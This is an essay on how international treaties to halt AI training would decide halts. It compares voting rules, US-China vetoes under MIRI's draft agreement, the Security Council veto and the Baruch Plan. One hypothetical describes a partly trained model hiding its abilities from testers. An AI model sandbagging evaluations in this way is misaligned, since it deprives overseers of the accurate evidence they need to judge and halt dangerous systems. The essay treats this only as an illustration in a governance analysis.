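# Voting rules, vetoes and appeals for an international decision to halt AI training

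## What a halt determination is and what the treaty proposals leave undecided

A conditional halt treaty is an agreement under which states let advanced AI development continue but promise to stop it if a stated danger condition is met. No such treaty is in force. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several proposals for international control of AI, largely because they worry that people could lose control of a sufficiently capable system.

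Some of these drafts set a fixed limit. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty, for example, would prohibit any model that takes more than 2.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, a FLOP being one basic arithmetic step by a computer. Applying such a limit takes little more than measurement. Other drafts use a condition such as "unacceptable risk", and because honest experts can disagree about whether it has been met, somebody has to decide. That formal decision, the halt determination, obliges the member states to stop whatever AI training the treaty covers. The deciding body is the council, panel or network of institutes that makes the determination. How that body reaches its decision usually gets only short treatment, but it matters a good deal more than that suggests.

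### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an essay for Time in November 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to loss of control. The idea builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal *Science* earlier that year. These are promises that take effect only if testers find a specified dangerous capability in a leading model. The condition is meant to make the treaty easier to sign, because it would restrict members much less until the danger is close. PauseAI, an activist group, has instead proposed a treaty that would pause development worldwide, which many people consider politically hopeless while the danger may still be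 far off.

The essay would have the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, decide how close is too close. They know how to evaluate models, and as public bodies they are independent of the mostly private laboratories. The essay concedes that the question will stay difficult but argues that someone has to answer it. It would let a laboratory keep developing general-purpose systems if the laboratory showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which the essay gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

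Four months later Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned the idea into a list of provisions. Regulation would begin at a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, which the institutes would set. The proposals they reviewed put the threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Above it, the institutes or other public bodies would examine models during development, with some access to their inner workings. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

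The acceptable level of risk is also unsettled. The paper cites an example from another industry, a US goal of keeping the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000, which is five times the figure in the essay. The institutes also could not simply measure a model against either number. According to the paper, nobody yet knew how to build evaluations that were valid, reliable and comprehensive, and the UK's institute had said that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

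### One determination from evidence to lifting

If the treaty were in force and a developer in a member state were training a model well above the threshold, a halt determination would pass through six stages: evidence, proposal, vote, halt, review and lifting. The Observatory's texts cover the evidence stage in some detail and the halt stage in outline.

Evidence would come mainly from the institute in the developer's own country. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests, which require security clearance, only on models from their own jurisdiction. They would therefore need to recognise one another's results. A state reluctant to support a halt could easily resist one by disputing a foreign institute's testing, without having to argue that the model is safe. China's position was awkward from the start because Scholefield and colleagues found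 no official national institute there, only five institutions that together did similar work, although the essay in Time lists China among the countries with an AI safety institute.

The test results may also be inconclusive. The paper takes up the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can do the test version of a dangerous task is not necessarily dangerous, though one that cannot do the task itself is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti wants tests realistic enough for their results to persuade policymakers to intervene. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a treaty of their own, would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, though they accept that a full demonstration is not possible in practice. The same test report could justify a halt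 under Miotti and Wasil's standard but not under Righetti's.

The Observatory's wording is unclear about what should happen when an institute is unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. Institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, which suggests that doubt is enough to stop the model. But the next sentence requires a pause if they determine that the model does pose such a risk, which suggests that it can continue until they do.

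Someone must then propose the halt to the deciding body, but neither the essay nor the paper specifies who may do so. If only the developer's home institute could make the proposal, its government could block it by pressuring the institute's officials. If any member could, a state that was behind in AI might propose halts to slow its rivals.

The largest gap concerns voting. The paper refers throughout to what "AISIs" determine, as though the institutes would reach one view, and it contains no voting rule and no provision for a split. If the British and American institutes judged the risk unacceptable and their Chinese counterpart did not, the provisions could be read to mean either that a single institute's finding is enough to trigger the pause or that all of them must agree.

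The essay and the paper differ on which training a halt determination would stop, and the paper is unclear about who would order the stop. The essay describes a general halt to potentially unsafe training, while the paper's provision applies only to the particular model that failed its assessment. The difference matters to a developer whose model is next to be assessed. The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but its recommendations make the member states responsible for carrying out the pause. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, a summary for general readers, repeats both statements. If the institutes hold the authority, their decision binds at once, but if the states hold it, each determination takes effect only if a government is willing to act against a company in its own territory. Other members could at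 least watch for cheating, since the paper proposes tracking chip sales and energy use and inspecting data centres.

The paper provides no appeal for a developer or government that thinks the institutes got it wrong, and no procedure for lifting a pause. A separate proposal that it reviews, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available. Someone would still have to decide whether that condition had been met, just as someone had to decide whether to start the halt. If both decisions require two thirds of the votes, a little over one third of the members can prevent a halt or keep one going indefinitely.

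Scholefield and colleagues present their treaty as an outline and expect further research to settle its precise provisions. Framework conventions, a common type of treaty, also leave details for later, with states agreeing on loose obligations first and specifying them in protocols. This is sensible for a compute threshold, which will need revision anyway, but harder to defend for the voting rule, because a government deciding whether to sign will want to know if other states could outvote it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, has published a full draft agreement rather than an outline.

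### The choices every design must make

Any design must specify who may propose a halt, who votes, what share of the votes a halt needs, who can block the decision, what happens if no decision is reached, and whether an appeal suspends the halt. The terms for these options come from the general practice of international organisations.

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on these choices. A deciding body has ten members, four of which are home to leading AI developers. After seeing the same evidence, all six of the other members vote for a halt, as does one of the four. The remaining three vote against.

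| Rule | What the rule requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority of two thirds | 7 of 10 votes | Halt |
| Qualified majority of three quarters | 8 of 10 votes | Training continues |
| Consensus | No member objects | Training continues |
| Veto for certain members | No veto holder votes against; here at least one does | Training continues |
| Double majority | A majority in each of the two groups | Training continues |
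| Weighted voting by computing capacity | More than half of the weighted votes; here the three objectors hold 60% | Training continues |
| Reversed default | The halt stands unless a majority votes to stop it | Halt |

A qualified majority is any required share above one half. Drafters must also specify whether the share is of all members or only of those who vote, because if only those who vote are counted, a state that stays away makes a halt easier to pass. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects, so every member in effect has a veto, the power to block what the others support. Some treaties give a veto to only a few members. A double majority requires a proposal to win separately in two groups, or by two measures such as number of states and population. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, based on a measure such as financial contribution or,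 in the table, computing capacity.

The default is the outcome when the body reaches no decision. In most designs, training continues unless those who want a halt gather enough votes. Under a reversed default, the halt takes effect, or stays in force, unless its opponents gather enough votes to stop it. The default can matter as much as the required share of votes, because a deadlock produces the outcome the drafters chose in advance.

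Appeals raise a similar timing issue. An appeal has suspensive effect if the decision is on hold until the appeal is over. This could be decisive for a halt determination, because a developer that may keep training during the appeal might finish the model before the judges rule. Without suspensive effect, a developer that was in the right bears all the losses from the delay, and a later ruling in its favour cannot give back the lost months.

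All these choices involve a risk of two errors. A false halt stops training that was safe, which wastes money, delays useful products and research, and makes members less willing to obey the next determination. A missed halt lets dangerous training continue, and if the fears behind these treaties are justified, the harm could be irreversible. Making a halt harder to pass reduces false halts but increases missed ones, and making it easier does the reverse. Disagreements about voting rules are often disagreements about which error to fear more, or about how likely the voters are to make each one.

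### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are discussing the risks of AI at the highest level, but so far the talks have been about warnings, testing and principles. The United States and China, whose membership the Observatory considers essential, agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would help with evidence, in the terms used above, but not with anything that comes after it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the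 channel or what would follow an alert.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In Shenzhen, President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

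Trump does not object to every shared rule. He and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But each government can interpret that commitment for itself. Accepting a deciding body that could order American companies to stop training would be a much larger concession, and it is unclear whether a US veto would make it acceptable.

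Britain is seeking a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for it on November 30 and hopes to agree it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the technology serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement contains no halt mechanism and does not specify who would step in. Britain will seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

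The letter from the UK's AI Security Institute on which Burnham based his warning gives some idea of the evidence a deciding body would have. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believes, though it remains "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A finding like this might be enough for a halt under a treaty that requires institutes to be convinced of safety, but probably not under one that requires them to establish danger.

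The timetable is not fixed. Burnham will host the G20 leaders in Manchester in November 2027, but he told MPs that the world could not wait until then. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks his plans could shift dramatically. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

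## Consensus among the leading AI powers

One way to fill the gap in the voting rules is to let the United States and China decide jointly, each with a veto. There are good reasons to do this, even though neither government could be outvoted, which looks like a serious weakness in a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe.

The most detailed version of this design is MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. The agreement is stricter than a conditional treaty because it would ban most frontier training from the start instead of waiting for a danger condition. But officials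 would still have to decide on particular training runs, and a conditional treaty could use the same voting rules.

### Why each country might need a veto

Neither government is likely to join a treaty under which other states could order it to stop. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to sign only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, and they think no agreement is viable without both countries. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments may disagree with a council of experts about how dangerous AI is or which dangers matter most. One government might worry mainly about mass unemployment and another about systems that escape human control. If the experts' view were binding, governments would lose some sovereignty, which Finke expects would make them less willing to sign and more likely to cheat. A veto would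 remove much of this worry about losing sovereignty.

The two governments would also have to carry out a halt themselves. No international force could shut down an American or Chinese data centre against the wishes of its government, so a vote that overrode Beijing might stop American training but not Chinese training. Scher and colleagues write that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying a pause between the two countries, neither concedes progress to a rival if both stop, but both will probably race if each expects the other to. Consensus suits this situation because a halt that both accept applies to both at once.

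The argument from speed is weaker. Scher and colleagues say that the agreement can respond fastest if few parties have to approve a change. Yet an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 that could also act quickly. Five seats went to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected members, with one vote each and no vetoes. Members had 24 hours to seek consensus on technical changes, after which a majority of those present and voting would decide. Since ten members made a quorum, six votes could have been enough to overrule the United States and China together. The later draft has no such time limit, so although two governments that agree can act within hours, a deadlock between them can last indefinitely.

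### How the draft distributes the power to block

The draft divides the deciding body's work between two organs. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, sets policy and adopts the budget. It also oversees the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff coordinate the tracking of chips and the monitoring of training. Under Article III, all "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

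Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP of computation, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. It leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP alone, an amount that would keep 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for around a week. For runs in between, a government must report the run in advance, including the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then be present at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either country's inspectors could therefore prevent a run in the other country, or in France if France had joined.

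Once training is under way, the technical body may monitor it. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. This order is the closest thing in the draft to a halt determination. Either Council member can apparently cancel it, because Article IV makes no exception to the veto over the technical body's decisions.

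So if the two governments disagree about a training run, it cannot start, but a run already under way can continue. This is odd because the evidence should be better once training has begun. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft does not specify whether an inspector could withdraw approval during a run. If so, either country could stop any monitored run, and the power to cancel pause orders would hardly matter.

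If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can use emergency powers to immediately change the computation limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Approval again requires both members, so either country can end the change by withholding its consent.

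It is less clear whether one country could end an emergency change before the 30 days are up. The general veto in Article III seems to allow this, but the emergency clause mentions the veto only for approval after the 30 days. In a November 2025 post, MIRI described the changes as effective for 30 days "unless the Council objects", which could mean that one member's objection is enough or that both members have to object.

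The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for a four-year term, so the appointment depends on both governments. A dispute over a successor could leave the post empty and nobody able to use the emergency powers. Recalling a Director-General also appears to need consensus, which would protect one who had angered only one of the two countries.

| Decision | What happens if the United States and China disagree |
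|---|---|
| Start a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The run does not start |
| Exempt a medical or other special run from the 10^24 limit | A veto prevents the exemption |
| Pause a run that is under way | A veto lets the run continue |
| Keep an emergency change beyond 30 days | The change lapses |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | No inspection takes place |
| Amend the agreement | The text stays as it is |

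Scher and colleagues count the last of these as a strength, because consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. But consensus also makes the limits just as hard to tighten. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued despite the draft's restrictions on research, after two years a training run at the 10^24 limit could reach a level of capability that had once taken nine times as much computation. The emergency power could lower the limit for a month, but both governments would have to agree to keep it lower after that.

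Lifting the restrictions could be difficult too. Finke warns that some actors may work to keep an agreement in place even after AI development has become safe. Under this draft, they would need to persuade only one of the two governments.

### A dangerous run in a member's own territory

Suppose an American company starts a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP that inspectors from both countries have approved. With 1,000 H100 chips at half their rated speed, the run will take about 19 days. On day 12, the technical body finds signs that the partly trained model is hiding its abilities from testers, and it orders a pause. The US government believes the test was faulty and vetoes the order, so training continues.

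China can then raise a concern under Article XI, the dispute procedure. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. If it uses all that time, its answer will arrive on day 17, less than two days before the run ends. Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they suggest that even five may be too many.

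If China is not satisfied with the answer, it can ask the Council to help settle the matter. The Council can have the technical body collect more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The draft sets no deadline for these steps. China could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council called for one, the United States would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection of its own site.

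The Council must find that a member has violated the agreement before it can take stronger measures, such as requiring extra monitoring, making the member give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending the use of force under Article XII. The accused member can probably block such a finding, though the draft does not settle the question. No article excludes a member from decisions about its own conduct, and Article III requires consensus for "proactive" decisions without defining the word. If a ruling on past conduct does not count as proactive, the draft contains no voting rule for it, and a one-to-one split would still produce no finding.

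MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement, suggests that the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. This is plausible if the accused is a small country, but much less so if the accused holds one of the Council's two seats. Excluding the accused would not help much, because the accuser would then be the sole judge. A larger council could exclude one member and still have several left to decide.

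In this example, the United States may not have violated the agreement. The run stayed below the limit, both inspectors had approved it, and the veto was lawful. China could invoke Article I, in which members promise not to permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but that promise covers only activities "as described in this Agreement". If the model turned out to be dangerous, the agreement would have failed to halt its training even though everyone had followed the rules.

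A secret run above 10^24 FLOP would be a clear violation but hard to prove. The United States could still block an inspection, so China would have to rely largely on its own intelligence services. The draft provides for this by having both countries run independent verification efforts and giving them all the information that the technical body receives.

### Acting without the Council

If a state cannot persuade the Council, Article XII still lets it take "Protective Actions" without a vote, provided it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets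 and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the article's requirements.

Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit rule strengthens the deterrent and makes it possible to set limits. They hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade governments to wait for a ruling first. The threat of such action could also change how members use their vetoes. In the example, the United States might hesitate to cancel the pause order if it believed China would then disable the data centre.

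Washington probably would not believe this. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case the target was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on an American data centre, or an American attack on a Chinese one, could start a war between nuclear powers. A government that thought its own training run was safe would probably not feel bound by a promise not to retaliate. The threat is therefore more credible against countries outside the Council than against the two whose disagreement causes the deadlock.

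The acting state also judges the evidence for itself. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but if it needs consensus to find that an attack was unnecessary or disproportionate, a Council member could block a finding against itself. That member could then impose a false halt by force and face no penalty under the agreement. Because the article covers only violations, it might not apply to a lawful run like the one in the example.

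Another objection comes from David Abecassis, who helped write the draft. He and two other critics of deterrence by sabotage have argued that powerful states might lack the necessary strategic foresight. An essay in AI Frontiers defends such deterrence on the ground that national security establishments will be aware of the stakes. This is probably true in general, but in the example China would have to recognise within a few days that one particular model was dangerous.

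Countries may also have less time to respond to cheating as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner than it could have at the start. A five-day dispute procedure would then take up a larger share of the response time. Scher and colleagues mention hardware that would let each country shut off the other's chips, but they leave it out of the draft.

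### Objections to a council of two

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might agree to halt AI training despite what they would give up, citing enemies who joined forces against a greater danger. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union. MIRI argues that Washington and Beijing would likewise have reason to set aside their rivalry if they came to see superintelligence as a threat at least as serious as Nazi Germany.

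MIRI accepts that the analogy is imperfect, and that one could object that the threat is not clear, not external or not something a coalition can defeat. The lack of clarity matters most for a voting rule, because the Council would have to agree on whether a particular model is dangerous, whereas Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union was obvious to the Allies. The post also describes a plausible world in which one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other only has enough doubt to hesitate. The second government could then cancel every pause order.

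Others think the two countries should not attempt such an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the current talks to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, unlike arms control negotiations. They would exclude export controls from the talks, whereas controls on chips are central to MIRI's agreement.

The disagreement is smaller in the short term. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they outline six stages, with the agreement coming only at the fourth. The first stages are joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The dialogue agreed in September 2026 fits among these early stages. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White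 House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that by November 11 Bessent was saying the two countries had launched it.

Another objection is that countries outside the agreement could keep training AI and overtake those that had stopped. MIRI replies that those outside would not have the chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. A coalition that controlled this supply chain could deny chips to outsiders and offer supervised computing capacity to countries that joined.

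But this reply depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have no seat on the Council. The Council can invite other members to its discussions, and any member can recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. An amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree on it, even if every other member objects. Other countries might reasonably hesitate to join on those terms.

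The draft allows the Council to expand, and Scher and colleagues expect it may add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Under the consensus rule, each new member brings another veto. If every member had an independent 90% chance of supporting a justified halt, two members would both support it 81% of the time, five would all support it 59% of the time, and fifteen only 21%. The decline might be less steep in practice because allied governments often vote together. Still, the consensus rule will be harder to keep as the Council grows. MIRI leaves open the possibility that the United States and China will remain its only members.

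## The Security Council and its veto

A treaty could instead leave the decision to halt training to the UN Security Council. The United States and China already hold vetoes there, along with Britain, France and Russia, and the Council can bind countries that never signed an AI treaty. This would address the problem of non-signatories, which MIRI's council of two leaves unsolved, but it would also let three more governments block a halt.

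### The rule in Article 27(3)

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter gives each of the Council's fifteen members one vote. Procedural decisions, such as whether to adjourn a meeting, need nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The ten non-permanent members can also block a decision if seven of them refuse to support it. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that relies partly on conversations with language models, the veto exists because the permanent members insisted on it, and the nine-vote requirement exists because everyone else insisted on it.

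A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. The phrase "concurring votes" seems to require all five to vote in favour, but the Council does not read it that way, and the International Court of Justice accepted the Council's reading in 1971. In January 2020, for example, the Council adopted a resolution on aid to Syria although four permanent members abstained. The rule is therefore somewhat looser than requiring five votes in favour, because a government can let a halt pass without endorsing it. If each permanent member independently had a 90% chance of voting for a justified halt and a 5% chance of abstaining, the halt would avoid a veto 77% of the time, compared with 59% if all five had to vote in favour.

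Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and on decisions about settlement through regional bodies. In 1947, for example, Britain did not vote when the Council recommended that it and Albania take their dispute over British warships damaged by mines to the International Court of Justice. The duty to abstain does not apply to Chapter VII, which the Council uses to issue binding orders, so a permanent member could vote against an order to halt training on its own territory.

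### What the Council could order

Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has read the phrase broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, and it could probably apply it to a dangerous training run. The closest precedent is Resolution 1696 of July 2006, in which the Council demanded, by 14 votes to 1, that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, including research and development. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass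 destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Some governments objected that the Council was acting as a world legislature, so an order about one model might meet less resistance than a permanent rule for all frontier training.

Either order would go far beyond current practice. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes states' international commitments on AI as soft law, meaning they are not legally binding.

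### Why a treaty might use the Council

The Council already exists, so nobody would have to negotiate its membership or wait for parliaments to ratify it. It also has a long record of imposing sanctions. And the veto keeps it from ordering a great power to do something that power would fight to prevent. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, American officials spent a long time in the 1940s looking for a formula that would let the Council override a permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let others send American forces into action without its consent.

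The permanent members include the states that host the leading AI developers. Most of these developers are in the United States and China, while Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and Mistral in Paris. The Council could fairly easily halt a training run in South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, but not in the countries where a dangerous model is most likely to appear.

MIRI's council has the same weakness, but the Security Council would also let Russia block a halt that the United States and China had agreed on, or demand concessions on an unrelated matter in return for abstaining. If Russia did block it, the two governments would have to act outside the Council, which suggests they would want a treaty body anyway.

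### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have argued before about whether a dangerous new technology justifies an exception to the veto. In January 1946 the UN set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

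Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Atomic Archive's transcript of his speech, lists five offences, from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. The latter is the nearest equivalent to an unauthorised training run. The Charter allowed any of the Council's five permanent members to block penalties, so he proposed an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was speed. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and the Council could not spend that time debating.

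Some on Baruch's own side disagreed with him. His plan grew out of a report by two groups, one under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and the other under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. According to Wu, both groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions. They saw international control as a warning system. If a country seized a plant, everyone would notice, and the other countries would have about a year to respond, by war if necessary. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months. Wu also suggests that Baruch distrusted the Soviet Union, which was already using its veto often.

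Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the agreement with the veto intact (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Gromyko told the Commission in July that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members.

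By December the gap had narrowed. Gromyko accepted that the control and inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases" (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union would have given up its veto over routine control while keeping it over punishment. Wu thinks Baruch may have missed an opening by insisting on his original terms. Baruch could have asked which cases were appropriate, and so moved the talks towards the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject than the veto.

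The Commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Cablegram UN1072* (1946), from the Australian delegation to the United Nations, lists Gromyko's three main objections: that the report did not place atomic control specifically within the Security Council system, that its proposals on the veto amounted to a revision of the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first.

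The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. The Council asked the Commission for more work in 1947. On 22 June 1948 it voted 9–2 for a resolution approving the Commission's three reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. In a telegram sent before the vote, the State Department had planned to respond to a veto with a second resolution that would only send the reports to the General Assembly. It intended to argue that this was a procedural matter and could not be vetoed. The second resolution passed 9–0, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the negotiations stopped that November.

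### Whether the veto was the real obstacle

On the day of the Commission's vote, Kihss called the veto over punishments the only major point of disagreement. Historians who have seen more of the record mostly doubt that settling that point would have produced an agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on documents from Stalin's papers, notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

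Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The Americans wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before they gave up anything comparable. They could then have collected the information and withdrawn, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in his country, and many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as long as war with the Soviet Union was possible.

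They also call the formal veto "strategically irrelevant", and critics made the same argument at the time. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Council. Time's *The Inflexibles* added that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept punishment.

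*Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that is right, changing the voting rule would not have saved the Baruch Plan, and might not be enough to save an AI treaty either.

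But Wallace's argument applies less well to a halt determination. He was discussing punishment after a violation, and the seizure of an atomic plant would have been obvious. If a permanent member vetoes a halt, there is no violation to punish, as with the American training run in the example under MIRI's draft. The veto could therefore do more damage in an AI treaty than it would have in Baruch's.

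Gromyko's concession of December 1946 suggests a possible compromise. A treaty body could make the halt determination by majority, while the permanent members kept their vetoes over sanctions and the use of force. A government that ignored the determination would escape Council penalties but would be openly breaching its obligations. Stalin might not have accepted this division in a final agreement, so the concession is only weak evidence that great powers would accept it today.

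### Vetoes that closed expert bodies

A deciding body of experts would still be subject to the veto if the Security Council had to keep renewing its mandate. In August 2015, with American and Russian support, the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The mechanism's mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017.

The United States wanted a vote on a one-year extension on 24 October. Russia asked the Council to wait until 7 November, because the investigators were due to report two days later on an attack at Khan Shaykhun. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, Russia lost the vote on delay by 4 votes to 8. That vote was procedural, so no veto applied. Russia then vetoed the extension. Supporters of an early vote said that renewal should not depend on what the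 investigators found. Uruguay recalled that a late extension in 2016 had left the investigation unable to operate for months and that many experienced staff had left.

A two-week delay was not unreasonable in itself, and Russia promised to accept clear evidence of guilt. The report then blamed the attack, which used the nerve agent sarin, on the Syrian government, Russia's ally. Russia rejected the findings and demanded substantial reforms (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). On 16 November it vetoed another proposed one-year extension. A rival Bolivian draft that Russia supported received only four votes, with seven against (UN News, *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*). The next day Russia vetoed even a 30-day extension proposed by Japan, and the investigation ended (UN News, *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew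 panel*, 2017).

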